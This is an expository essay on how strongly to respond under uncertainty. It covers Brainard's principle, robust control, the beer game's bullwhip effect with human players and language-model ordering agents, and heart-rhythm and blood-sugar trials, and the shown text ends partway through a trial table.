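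The strong rule depends on getting the lag right. If a policymaker applies the rule for a four-period lag to an economy where policy takes effect after only one period, Cooper and Fischer's equations give a deviation that changes sign every period and never dies away. The opposite mistake, applying the one-period rule when the lag is four, is milder. It leaves a variance of 1.11, compared with 1.33 under no policy and 1.00 at best. In this model, a policymaker who is unsure of the lag should plan for the shorter one.

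When the lag varies at random, the best response to recent changes gets weaker, which supports Friedman. But Cooper and Fischer also found that a weak response always does better than a fixed policy in their model, provided that deviations tend to carry over from one period to the next. Friedman's formula shows why, since the benefit of a well-aimed policy grows in proportion to its size, while the variance it adds grows with the square of its size. A small enough policy therefore adds very little variance relative to its benefit.

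### Brainard's principle

Even with no delay, a policymaker may not know how far an action will move the economy. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, worked out the best response in that case. Let G be the gap to close and A the size of the action. Each unit of action has an uncertain effect, with mean b and variance s². The expected squared miss is

(G − bA)² + s²A²

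The first term is the square of the average miss. The second is the variance that the action itself adds, which grows as the action gets larger. The total is smallest when

A = bG / (b² + s²)

so the best action closes a share b²/(b² + s²) of the gap on average. With b = 1 and s = 0.5, that is 1/1.25, or 80%. The table keeps b at 1 and compares this action with one that aims to close the whole gap. Doing nothing would give an expected squared miss of 1.

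| Standard deviation of effect (s) | Best share of gap to close | Expected squared miss, best action | Expected squared miss, full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Caution makes little difference when the policymaker has a fair idea of a policy's effect. When the standard deviation of the effect is as large as its mean, full correction is no better than doing nothing, and when it is larger, full correction is worse.

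The result applies only to uncertainty about the action's effect. Barlevy (2010) explains in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* that an unpredictable shock to the economy adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the policymaker does, so it doesn't change the best action. Bad data can still justify a weaker response if the policymaker follows a simple rule that reacts to figures as published. The Australian paper describes research in which allowing for errors in early estimates of spare capacity made the best such rule for the United States considerably less aggressive.

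A weaker instrument can require a larger or smaller action. With s fixed at 0.5 and a gap of 1, the best action is 0.8 when the average effect is 1, and it rises to 1.0 when the average effect is 0.5. When the average effect falls to 0.1, the best action is only about 0.4, because the instrument then has a large chance of pushing the wrong way.

Brainard's derivation assumes a single period, a quadratic loss and known probabilities. With one period, the policymaker cannot observe the result and adjust again. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* drops that assumption and still finds that policy should adjust gradually, although a policymaker also learns less about the instrument's strength from small steps. A quadratic loss treats an overshoot and an undershoot of the same size as equally bad, and it does not represent a point at which the system collapses.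 Economists have criticized the assumption of known probabilities most.

Central bankers took up the principle anyway. In *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech given as vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, Jefferson (2024) describes its use in the 1990s. Unemployment had fallen below the level many analysts thought sustainable, which would normally be a reason to raise interest rates. Fed chairman Alan Greenspan suspected that new technology had changed that level, and he repeatedly persuaded his colleagues to wait one more meeting. Inflation fell from above 2% in 1996 to below 2% in the following two years, the economy added 9.3 million jobs, and the Fed raised rates only once. This is a single case, and people remember it partly because it turned out well.

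### Estimated effects and the safety of doing nothing

Policymakers have to estimate the effect of an action from data, and applied work commonly treats the estimate as exact. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) studies the consequences of this "plug-in" approach. If the goal is to move an outcome by 1 and the estimated effect per unit of action is X, the plug-in rule sets the action to 1/X. An estimate of 0.1 leads to an action of 10, even if the standard error is 1 and the estimate is mostly noise. The Brainard-style rule, X/(X² + σ²), where σ is the standard error, gives an action of about 0.1. For an estimate of 2 with the same standard error, the two rules give 0.5 and 0.4, so the Brainard-style rule reduces the action mainly when the estimate is small relative to its standard error.

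If the true effect is as large as the standard error, the plug-in rule gives a worse outcome than doing nothing 31% of the time. In the simplest cases its expected loss is infinite, because small estimates of the effect lead to very large actions.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, with two or more targets, doing nothing has the best worst case of any rule. An instrument might move two targets in opposite directions, so any gain on one is a loss on the other, and acting on noisy estimates then only adds noise. They still recommend the cautious rule because, with a single instrument, its worst case is at most 10.4% worse than that of doing nothing, and it does much better over most of the possibilities.

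That guarantee holds only because the expected loss from inaction is the same whatever the policy's effects are. The model does not include the possibility of collapse. A policymaker who doesn't know how bad things will get without action has no such safe option.

### The case for a stronger response

If nobody can assign probabilities to the possibilities, a policymaker might choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Economists call this robust control. Its early applications to monetary policy tended to favor stronger responses than Brainard did. Jefferson says the same of ambiguity aversion, a related approach to this kind of uncertainty.

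Barlevy argues that the stronger response came from the particular models, not from the focus on worst cases. Brainard's problem supports this. Suppose the policymaker knows only that the effect per unit lies between two limits, equally far above and below 1. If both limits are positive, full correction gives the smallest worst-case gap. If the lower limit is below zero, the instrument might widen the gap, and the best choice is to do nothing. The worst-case approach can therefore favor either full correction or no action, depending on whether the instrument might have the opposite of its intended effect.

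Policymakers can also be uncertain about how long a deviation will last. Suppose a policymaker wants to minimize the square of the correction plus the square of the deviation in the next period, and whatever is left uncorrected carries over at an average rate of 0.9. If that rate is certain, the policymaker should correct 45% of the deviation. If it has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best share rises to 51%, because the uncorrected part might grow. The uncertainty here multiplies the part left uncorrected, rather than the action as in Brainard's analysis. Jefferson notes that when the persistence of inflation is uncertain, Brainard's approach and the worst-case approaches both tend to imply a stronger response than under certainty.

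A system that diverges when left alone also needs a minimum amount of intervention to stabilize it. Chatelain and Ralf describe economist John Taylor's model, in which inflation continues at its current rate unless real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) restrain spending. If the central bank holds its rate fixed while inflation rises, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms and inflation rises further. With illustrative numbers, inflation's deviation from its normal level grows by 10% per period when the bank does nothing, and by 5% when it raises its rate by half a point for each point of inflation. The deviation shrinks only when the bank raises its rate by more than a full point for each point of inflation. Chatelain and Ralf credit the Fed's policy under Paul Volcker from 1979 to 1982 with changing US inflation from a series that drifted without limit to one that returned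 to a normal level.

The 2008 financial crisis also involved the danger of collapse. In Jefferson's account, the Fed cut its rate by half a point in September 2007, continued with quarter-point cuts, and moved faster in January 2008. By June it had paused because inflation was well over 2% and rising. After conditions worsened sharply in September, it quickly cut the rate to almost zero and took extraordinary steps to support the financial system. Policymakers also knew they might soon have no room for further cuts, which was a reason to act forcefully at once. Jefferson concludes that in a crisis "we will do whatever it takes" probably works better than "we will take cautious steps", though he was speaking for the institution that had acted.

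Brainard's quadratic loss leaves out the danger that the economy will collapse if the policymaker does too little. Suppose the economy has a shortfall of 10 and collapses if more than 5 remains after the policymaker acts. Let the effect per unit of action be normally distributed with mean b = 1 and standard deviation s = 0.5. Under Brainard's loss, the best action is 8, which leaves a 23% chance of collapse. An action of 10, the full correction, lowers that chance to 16%, and an action of 15 lowers it to 9% but overshoots on average. If overshooting does some harm but doesn't cause a collapse, the larger action may well be safer.

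### When people expect caution

Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), economists at the Banque de France, object to Brainard on the grounds that inflation depends partly on what people expect the central bank to do. Their paper, *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, adds these expectations to Brainard's model.

Suppose everyone can see a shock coming that would raise inflation by one point. A central bank with b = 1 and s = 0.5 offsets 80% of it and accepts the other 0.2 points. Firms foresee this and raise their prices to match, adding another 0.2 points of pressure. The bank offsets 80% of that too, leaving 0.04 points, which firms also anticipate, and so on. Inflation ends up 0.25 points above target. In total, the bank has offset 80% of 1.25 points of pressure, or one full point. It has raised real interest rates as much as a bank that ignored its uncertainty would have,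 yet it still misses the target. If s equals b, inflation ends up a whole point above target for the same rise in rates.

The argument is weaker when nobody foresees the shock, because the bank then misses by only 0.2, as Brainard intended. In a version of the model where people learn about the shock gradually, the bank can start cautiously but must eventually do as much as if it had no doubts. The Banque de France economists say that their model is too simple to estimate how much harm caution does in practice. Still, the mechanism should affect any controller whose system contains people who forecast its actions. Such a controller might do better to commit publicly to a full response, even though a smaller one looks best each time it decides.

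### What the historical record shows

To test whether active policy destabilized economies, economists have simulated the past under a fixed rule for money growth. Bordo and Schwartz, who favor such a rule, report mixed results. Friedman found that a rule would have done better than the Fed did between the world wars. For the period from World War II to the mid-1960s, most studies found that the Fed did better than a rule of 3% or 4% money growth a year would have. A study of nine industrial countries found that a rule would have made growth much steadier from the late 1960s to the late 1970s. Another study concluded that US policy was destabilizing for much of the postwar period.

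All these simulations need a model of how the economy would have behaved under a different policy, and data from a managed economy are a poor guide to that. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) illustrates this using a model in which strong demand raises inflation. If the central bank never responds to inflation, a regression correctly estimates the strength of this effect. As the bank responds more strongly, the estimate falls and can turn negative, and in the extreme case the regression measures only the bank's policy rule.

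British "stop-go" policy of the 1950s and 1960s is a common example of overcorrection. Governments stimulated demand when unemployment rose. Imports then grew and put pressure on the pound, which was fixed against the dollar, so the government raised interest rates and restrained spending until unemployment rose again. The economist Christopher Dow concluded in a 1964 history of the period that budgetary and monetary policy had destabilized the domestic economy. Labour won the 1964 election promising to end stop-go, but markets expected it to devalue the pound. After three years of pressure, it cut the pound from $2.80 to $2.40 in November 1967.

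Late and excessive corrections explain only part of this. British governments had two targets, employment and the balance of payments, but relied mainly on one instrument, total demand, which improved one target at the expense of the other. Montiel Olea and colleagues find action hardest to justify in this situation. Even a perfectly timed policy would have faced the same conflict until the government changed the exchange rate or gave up one of the targets.

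Economists have also compared the US economy before and after governments adopted stabilization policy. DeLong and Summers (1984), in *The Changing Cyclical Variability of Economic Activity in the United States*, found that output was much steadier after World War II. The standard deviation of quarterly growth fell from 4.6% in 1893–1915 to 1.1% in 1947–1982, and that of the gap between actual and normal output fell from 6.1% to 3.4%.

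They doubted that discretionary policy deserved much of the credit. If policymakers had been offsetting shocks, the effects should have faded faster than before, but weak evidence suggested that the effects lasted longer. They gave more weight to taxes and benefits that adjust automatically, wider access to consumer credit, and less flexible prices, which prevented damaging deflations.

Christina Romer argued later in the 1980s that much of the improvement came from how the data were constructed. Statisticians had estimated older output largely from the production of goods, assuming that the rest of the economy moved with it in a fixed way. DeLong and Summers knew this and thought it hid some of the early swings, but Romer thought it exaggerated them because total output varies less than the production of goods. On her figures, the variance of output was only about 15% higher before World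 War I than after World War II, and the variance of unemployment about 36% higher, differences that could be due to chance.

Neither view supports the strong claim that active policy made the US economy less stable than before. If Romer is right, decades of effort achieved little overall, and if DeLong and Summers are right, stability improved mostly for reasons other than active policy. The comparison also can't separate the effects of policy from luck, because the two periods had different shocks. Automatic stabilizers look best in this comparison, and Friedman's 1948 plan would have kept them.

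### When to respond weakly and when to respond early

How strongly a policy should respond to a deviation depends more on what happens if nobody acts than on the total amount of uncertainty. If the deviation fades by itself, a small response gives most of the benefit, and a policy that takes effect after the deviation has passed does only harm. A small response is also better when the action's effect is poorly known, especially if it might make the deviation worse, and when the action would improve one target at the expense of another.

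If a deviation grows when left alone, too small a response only slows its growth. A large early response is then better, provided that policymakers can be confident it pushes in the right direction. The same is true when the system is near a threshold for collapse, or when policymakers will soon run out of means to act. The case for a full response is also stronger when people anticipate the policymaker's caution, but only for disturbances they can foresee.

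Both sets of conditions can hold at once, as when correcting a dangerous deviation requires a poorly understood instrument. A small trial action might then be worth the delay. In Brainard's model with b = 1, suppose a harmless trial reduces s from 1 to 0.5. The expected squared miss falls from 0.50 to 0.20 times the square of the gap. If only the final miss counts, the trial is worthwhile unless the gap grows by more than about 58% while the policymaker waits for the result.

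## How people and language models over-order when supplies arrive late

Since the 1980s, researchers have put people, and recently language models, in charge of simulated inventories where deliveries take weeks, and compared their orders with those of simple rules. The simulations can be rerun with different decision-makers, which allows a comparison that isn't possible in a real economy, because nobody can rerun one without its central bank.

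An inventory is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, like the water in a bath. The rates that change a stock are called flows. Here the flows are deliveries, which add to the inventory, and sales, which take from it. A manager can't set the inventory directly and can only place orders, which are delivered later. The goods ordered but not yet received form a second stock, called the supply line.

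Suppose a shop usually sells 4 units a week, orders 4 a week to replace them, and waits three weeks for each delivery. If sales are unusually high one week, the stock dips and then recovers when the replacements arrive. Then a burst pipe ruins 12 units, which the usual orders won't replace because they only cover units sold. A manager who counts the units already on order will order an extra 12 once and wait, but one who looks only at the shelves will still see 12 missing in the second and third weeks and order another 12 each time.

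| Week | Order, counting the supply line | Stock relative to target | Order, ignoring the supply line | Stock relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | −12 | 16 | −12 |
| 2 | 4 | −12 | 16 | −12 |
| 3 | 4 | −12 | 16 | −12 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The second manager orders 36 extra units to fill a gap of 12 and overshoots by 24. If the shop can't send goods back, the surplus lasts until week 13. By then the manager has ordered nothing for eight weeks, so the stock falls 8 units short and the cycle starts again. Meanwhile, the supplier sees weekly orders jump from 4 to 16 and then drop to zero, although customers bought 4 units every week.

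Both managers try to correct the whole gap, which is a gain of 1. With this delay, the stability limit is only 0.62 for a system that stays where it is when left alone. The first manager avoids instability by counting orders already placed as corrections already made.

### The beer game

The standard experiment on this mistake is the beer game, which MIT developed to teach management students about economic dynamics. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, each player orders from the next one up the chain, and the factory brews the beer. An order takes at least four weeks to arrive, or three at the factory. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but can't supply costs $1.00. The team tries to minimize its total cost, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer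 demand.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1989) analyzed games played by students and business executives. Every player began with 12 cases, and 4 cases a week moved through the chain. In week 5 customer demand rose to 8 cases and stayed there. Each player had put a dollar into a pot for the team with the lowest cost. The organizers announced a game of 50 weeks but stopped after about 36, so that players wouldn't run down their stock as the end approached. Of 48 games, Sterman kept the 11 with reliable written records, which covered 44 players. Teams with wild swings were slightly more likely to make accounting errors, so the results probably make players look a little better than they were.

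| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of weekly orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |

This growth in order swings from the customer to the factory is called the bullwhip effect. Inventories ran out, then piled up far above their starting level, in cycles of about 21 weeks. The average team's costs were $2,028.

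To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a simple rule to each one's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

The order can't go below zero, and the stock counts as negative when a player owes beer. Here α is the gain, and β is the weight that the player puts on the supply line. A player with β = 1 counts all the beer on order, while one with β = 0 forgets each order until the beer arrives. On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders. The mean gain was 0.26 and the mean weight was 0.34, so the average player counted about a third of the beer on its way. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds.

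A gain of 0.26 is modest enough that, with a four-week delay, ordering would be stable even if a player ignored the supply line entirely, as long as the supplier never ran out. But suppliers in the game run out, which lengthens the delay just when orders are largest, and each player amplifies the swings in the orders they receive.

Individual players could make this much worse or much better. The factory player on a team called Grizzly had a gain of 0.65 and gave the supply line a weight of zero. When a backlog appeared, this player ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week for three weeks before any of that beer arrived. Orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and inventory later reached 69 cases that no one was buying. The factory player on team Suds received even more variable orders from its distributor, but this player had a gain of 0.35 and counted the whole supply line. The Suds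 factory's orders varied less than the ones it received.

Sterman also searched by computer for the values that would have minimized the rule's cost, using only information the players had. The lowest team cost was $204, a tenth of what real teams paid, with the gain and the weight both set to 1 and a demand forecast that never changed. With these values, a player orders enough each week to restore the total of stock and supply line to a fixed target. Each order raises that total and each sale lowers it, so apart from a possible adjustment at the start, the player orders whatever the customer below has just ordered.

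That is about as close as a player can get to leaving the chain alone while still supplying beer. It works well partly because demand changed only once, and an inventory of 12 cases was enough to absorb the change. If sales kept rising, players would also need a forecast.

The players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch the demand they had faced, most drew it rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. Few suggested their own orders had caused the swings, and many thought they needed better forecasts. Players who blame the customers have little reason to change their ordering rule, so experience alone may not fix the problem.

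Sterman doesn't believe that managers of real firms forget their own orders, but he notes that in markets such as commercial construction, each firm knows only its own plans, so nobody sees the supply line of the whole market.

Firms can also produce a bullwhip through choices that make sense for each of them, such as ordering in large batches, revising forecasts, buying ahead of price rises, or padding orders when a supplier is rationing. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) recounts how Croson and Donohue removed all four of these causes from the game and told every player the distribution of customer demand. The bullwhip remained, and Croson and Donohue traced part of it to the same neglect of the supply line.

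### Language models as players

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each of the four roles to a separate AI agent. All four agents in a game ran on the same language model. Every week, each agent received a short text listing its inventory, backlog, incoming order, latest delivery and costs, and replied with the number of cases to order. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in teams.

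The choice of model made the largest difference to costs. In games of 20 weeks, student teams had average costs of $3,207. Agents running on GPT-4o mini averaged $7,093, and those on the newer GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142. Costs were $11,743 with Llama 3.3 70B and $2,080 with its successor, Llama 4 Maverick.

A few disastrous teams raise the student average, however. The median cost among the 11 teams was $1,735, lower than for either GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick. Only the small Qwen model, at $728, clearly beat the median team, and the best student team did slightly better than Qwen. This model is named Qwen-3 4B in the main text but Qwen2.5 3B in the appendix's 20-week figures. The study's headline saving of up to 80% compares its best setup with the student average, and the saving against the median team is 62%.

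Long and colleagues then ran each setup 30 times over 25 weeks, without changing the customer demand, the instructions or the rules.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | $1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | $2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | $406 | 26% |

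Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different order each time. With two of the three models, the most expensive run cost more than twice the average. A company that tested such a system only once could easily misjudge it.

The newer models incurred lower costs than the old ones, but their costs were no more predictable. In the 20-week games, the standard deviation of costs ranged from 13% of the average for GPT-4o mini to 46% for Llama 4 Maverick. In dollars, the two standard deviations were almost the same, roughly $920 and $960, because GPT-4o mini's average cost was much higher.

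### How small differences grow along the chain

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns swings in orders within one game. Long and colleagues also measure how much orders vary across repeated games, calculating the variance for each role and week. Agents that ordered identically in every game would have a variance of zero. An "agent bullwhip" occurs when this variance grows from the retailer toward the factory, or from one week to the next within the same role.

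Both happened with Qwen-3 4B, although customer demand was identical in all 30 runs. In week 15, for example, the retailers' orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributors' and factories' orders varied widely. The spread also widened as the game went on. An early difference in one order changes the inventory and backlog that the agent responds to in later weeks.

The researchers repeated the test with customers who bought 4 cases every week. In the classic game, the chain starts in balance at that level of demand and stays balanced as long as players keep ordering 4 cases. The agents' orders still spread out, again most at the factory and in later weeks. No outside event had disturbed the chain, so the agents' own decisions must have caused the instability.

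A mathematical model in the same study helps to explain how this can happen even if every agent counts its supply line in full. Each agent in the model keeps a demand forecast and, every week, moves it a fraction λ of the way toward the latest order received. It then orders enough to bring its stock plus supply line up to θ times the forecast, where θ is usually the delivery time plus one week. Each target also contains a random error of the same average size. From one level to the next, the existing variance grows by a factor of at least

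Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

and each agent adds errors of its own. With a delivery time of three weeks, θ is 4. If λ is 0.2, then Γ is about 3.3, and the variance between runs is at least 50 times as large at the factory as at the retailer. With λ at 0.05, the lower bound drops to about 7.5 times. If the agents never revise their forecasts, their errors only add up, and the factory's variance is four times the retailer's.

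A forecast revision has a large effect because it changes the target for several weeks of supply at once. An agent that raises its forecast by one case a week raises its target for stock and outstanding orders by four cases, and the agent above it may interpret the extra order as a change in demand.

Scripted policies show the same difference. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested a textbook rule with λ = 0.2 in a four-company chain. At the retailer, the variance of orders was about 6 times that of customer demand, and at the top of the chain it was 41 times. A script that passed on each order as it came kept the ratio between 0.7 and 1.0. In simulations by Joo and colleagues, a rule with a fixed target kept the ratio nearly as low, at 1.06 to 1.19.

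### What made the agents steadier

To reduce the randomness in the agents' orders, Long and colleagues drew 10 or 100 answers for each order and used the most common one. The orders still varied widely between runs, and taking the median didn't help either. The researchers conclude that the agents lacked a sound ordering policy, since they overreacted to backlogs and neglected goods in transit. Voting can't remove a flaw that all the answers share. But a shared flaw alone would make every run go wrong in the same way, so some randomness must have survived the vote, and the supply chain then amplified it.

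A spending limit worked much better. Each agent's orders could not exceed a fixed budget, which prevented very large orders after a shortage. In the 20-week games, the limit cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen the saving was only 3%, but in the longer games the limit lowered Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. The variation between runs fell from 26% to 12% of the average. The limit in that test was twice total customer demand, which a real company would have to guess in advance.

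More information sometimes made the models perform worse. When a central agent told all four players what customers had bought that week, costs fell for every model, by 7% to 38%. Adding a five-week history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone. Information about goods in transit, which players in Sterman's experiment neglected, brought limited benefits and often increased the bullwhip, so evidently an agent can have this information in its prompt and still not use it properly.

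Rewording the goal had mixed effects too. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44% when it was told to minimize a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of "total costs". GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22% in Long and colleagues' figures, though they call the effect on advanced models negligible.

The largest improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower costs. The researchers trained Qwen-3 4B on games with randomly varying demand, then tested it on the classic jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases.

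| Qwen-3 4B, 30 runs of 25 weeks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $1,585 | $952 |
| Highest cost | $2,847 | $1,353 |
| Standard deviation as share of average | 26% | 13% |

After training, no agent in any role ordered 100 or more cases in a week, even without a budget. Much of the instability therefore came from a bad ordering policy that training could replace, although training left the model just as able to give random answers.

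Training worked when all four roles shared one model, which learned from the games of the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory together. When the researchers trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Even the shared model did best with a reward based on each agent's own later costs, so the shared experience seems to have mattered more than a shared goal. Separate companies that each tune an agent on their own results would resemble the separately trained version.

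### Do more capable models over-order less?

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly caused smaller swings and lower costs in these experiments. This is evidence against the idea that more capable agents simply destabilize a supply chain more. However, the improvement was uneven and not enough to make the models reliable.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models with two non-reasoning models in 20-week beer games, running each setup 32 times. Customer demand varied at random between 0 and 8 cases, with a variance of about 6.7. The median variance of orders was 18.7 with DeepSeek-V3 and 12.3 with its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. It was 23.1 with GPT-4.1 and 13.9 with GPT-5. Two groups of human players had medians of 20.5 and 30.9. Even with the reasoning models, orders had roughly twice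 the variance of demand. The medians fell for all four models when the agents could see each other's inventories.

A model that places a single order well may still do poorly when it has to order repeatedly. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and a small Gemini model overcame common human biases in a single-order task but did poorly on the bullwhip effect.

Small reasoning models are not reliably steady either. Amar tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and at the top of the chain it was 13 to 179 times. This was mostly because the models ordered in bursts, although nothing in the game rewarded large batches. When customers were buying about 12 units per period, one typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0.

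Amar's pilot used only three demand patterns and games of 12 periods, and the results depended heavily on chance. Two runs with the same model, demand and settings gave variance ratios of 8 and 134 at the top of the chain. At first, the software also recorded a failed call to a model as an order of zero, which made the agents look more erratic than they were.

People may be even worse at controlling these systems than language models are. In the 2026 pilot *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, participants managed a production process with two stocks. Once a day for 25 days, they set the rate at which material entered, trying to bring the output to a target rate. ChatGPT agents did better than people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule based on Little's law. Under this law, the amount inside a process equals the rate of flow times the time each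 unit spends there. A factory that wants 10 units a day from a five-day process needs 50 units in progress, just as a shop needs enough goods on order to cover its delivery time.

Joo and colleagues directly measured how much of the supply line newer models count. Four agents ran a chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the last two. In normal conditions, none of the four models tested produced a bullwhip, as orders varied less than customer demand at every level. However, the two Claude models held a lot of expensive stock.

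The researchers then added a typhoon warning that gave a 50% chance of the port closing for three days. A later update raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. They ran the same chain with and without the warning and reused each model's answers until the prompts began to differ. Demand was identical in both cases, and so was the history up to the first warning, so the runs without the warning serve as a no-intervention baseline.

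The importer would lose about 12 units of supply in a closure. A reference rule raised the importer's target stock by the expected loss, which is 6 units at a 50% chance of closure. This led the chain as a whole to order 14 extra units when the update pointed toward a closure. The table shows the models' extra orders in the same situation and the effect of the warning on expected cost over all outcomes.

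| Model | Share of supply line counted | Extra units ordered | Change in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 12.5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 25.7 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 46.8 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 33.1 | +169 |

Three of the four models counted more of the supply line than Sterman's players, who counted 34% on average. The warning raised average costs for all four models, but the increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance. Costs rose for the Claude chains in each of the 10 demand patterns tested.

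Sonnet's result was the worst by far, although Opus ordered more during the warning. At the retailer and the factory, Sonnet's agents ordered more when more goods were already on the way. The importer also increased its orders while the port was closed, when nothing could arrive. Meanwhile, the wholesaler drew down the importer's remaining stock. When the typhoon closed the port after such an update, the importer's backlog was three times as large as without the warning. With only four models, this is weak evidence that neglecting the supply line caused the loss, but the sequence of orders fits that explanation.

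In 1,000 simulated demand patterns, the best policy tested reduced expected costs by only about 1%. It added half the expected loss to the importer's stock and nothing anywhere else. When every company added the full expected loss, costs rose by nearly 10%, because the retailer and wholesaler pulled goods away from the importer, the only one of the three that the port supplied directly.

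## What past interventions in medicine, forests and power grids show

To judge whether an intervention destabilized a patient, a forest or a power grid, we need to know whether the system was stable when left alone, how the action made it worse, and what would have happened otherwise. Outside a simulation, the last of these is usually the hardest to establish. Randomized trials handle it best, because investigators decide by chance who gets the treatment, and the patients who don't get it show what the no-intervention baseline looks like. (The same method works for AI agents.)

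### Suppressing extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs to suppress them, hoping to prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether this worked. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a medical review, the investigators enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and the other 743 a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of 10 months, because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported the final totals, which the table breaks down by cause.

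| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. Trials stopped early because of a large difference tend to overestimate that difference, but even the lower end of the review's confidence interval is a 60% increase in the risk of death.

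The drugs did suppress the extra beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that abnormal rhythms and episodes of poor blood supply were about as common with or without treatment, but were more often fatal in patients taking the drugs. The treatment removed small disturbances, which the heart recovers from by itself, and made large ones harder to survive.

Most of these patients were stable without the drugs. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports a one-year death rate of 3.9% on placebo, which was low compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors. Doctors were right to want their patients to live, but they wrongly assumed that fewer extra beats meant a safer heart. That mistake caused the harm, rather than delay or overcorrection.

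Doctors would have been unlikely to discover the error in that model from experience. A doctor who treated 20 such patients for 10 months would expect 1.7 deaths instead of 0.7, a difference too small to notice, and would see steady improvement on the heart monitors. The investigators then tested a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't receive it, and that trial also ended early.

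Doctors may then have drawn too broad a lesson from CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that they stopped using flecainide for many heart conditions that CAST never studied. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that few CAST patients had been treated for blocked arteries (19% had their arteries reopened and another 19% had bypass surgery). If these reviewers are right, too much caution has since kept some patients from a drug that would have helped them.

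### How tightly to control blood sugar

CAST compared treatment with no treatment, but the NICE-SUGAR trial compared two strengths of the same treatment. Its results therefore bear on gain and choice of target rather than on whether to intervene. Blood sugar often rises in critically ill patients, and insulin lowers it. According to Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR*, a Belgian trial in 2001 found that keeping blood sugar close to normal saved lives among mostly surgical patients. A 2006 trial of medical patients at the same center didn't reproduce the benefit.

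In *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009), Finfer, Chittock and colleagues randomly assigned 6,104 adults in intensive care to a tight or a looser blood sugar target and counted deaths from any cause over 90 days. The table also includes blood sugar readings from ClinCalc's *NICE-SUGAR Brief Summary* (2013).

| | Tight control | Looser control |
|---|---|---|
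| Target (mg per deciliter) | 81 to 108 | 180 or less |
| Average morning blood sugar | 118 | 145 |
| Patients with severely low blood sugar (below 40) | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Deaths within 90 days | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) |

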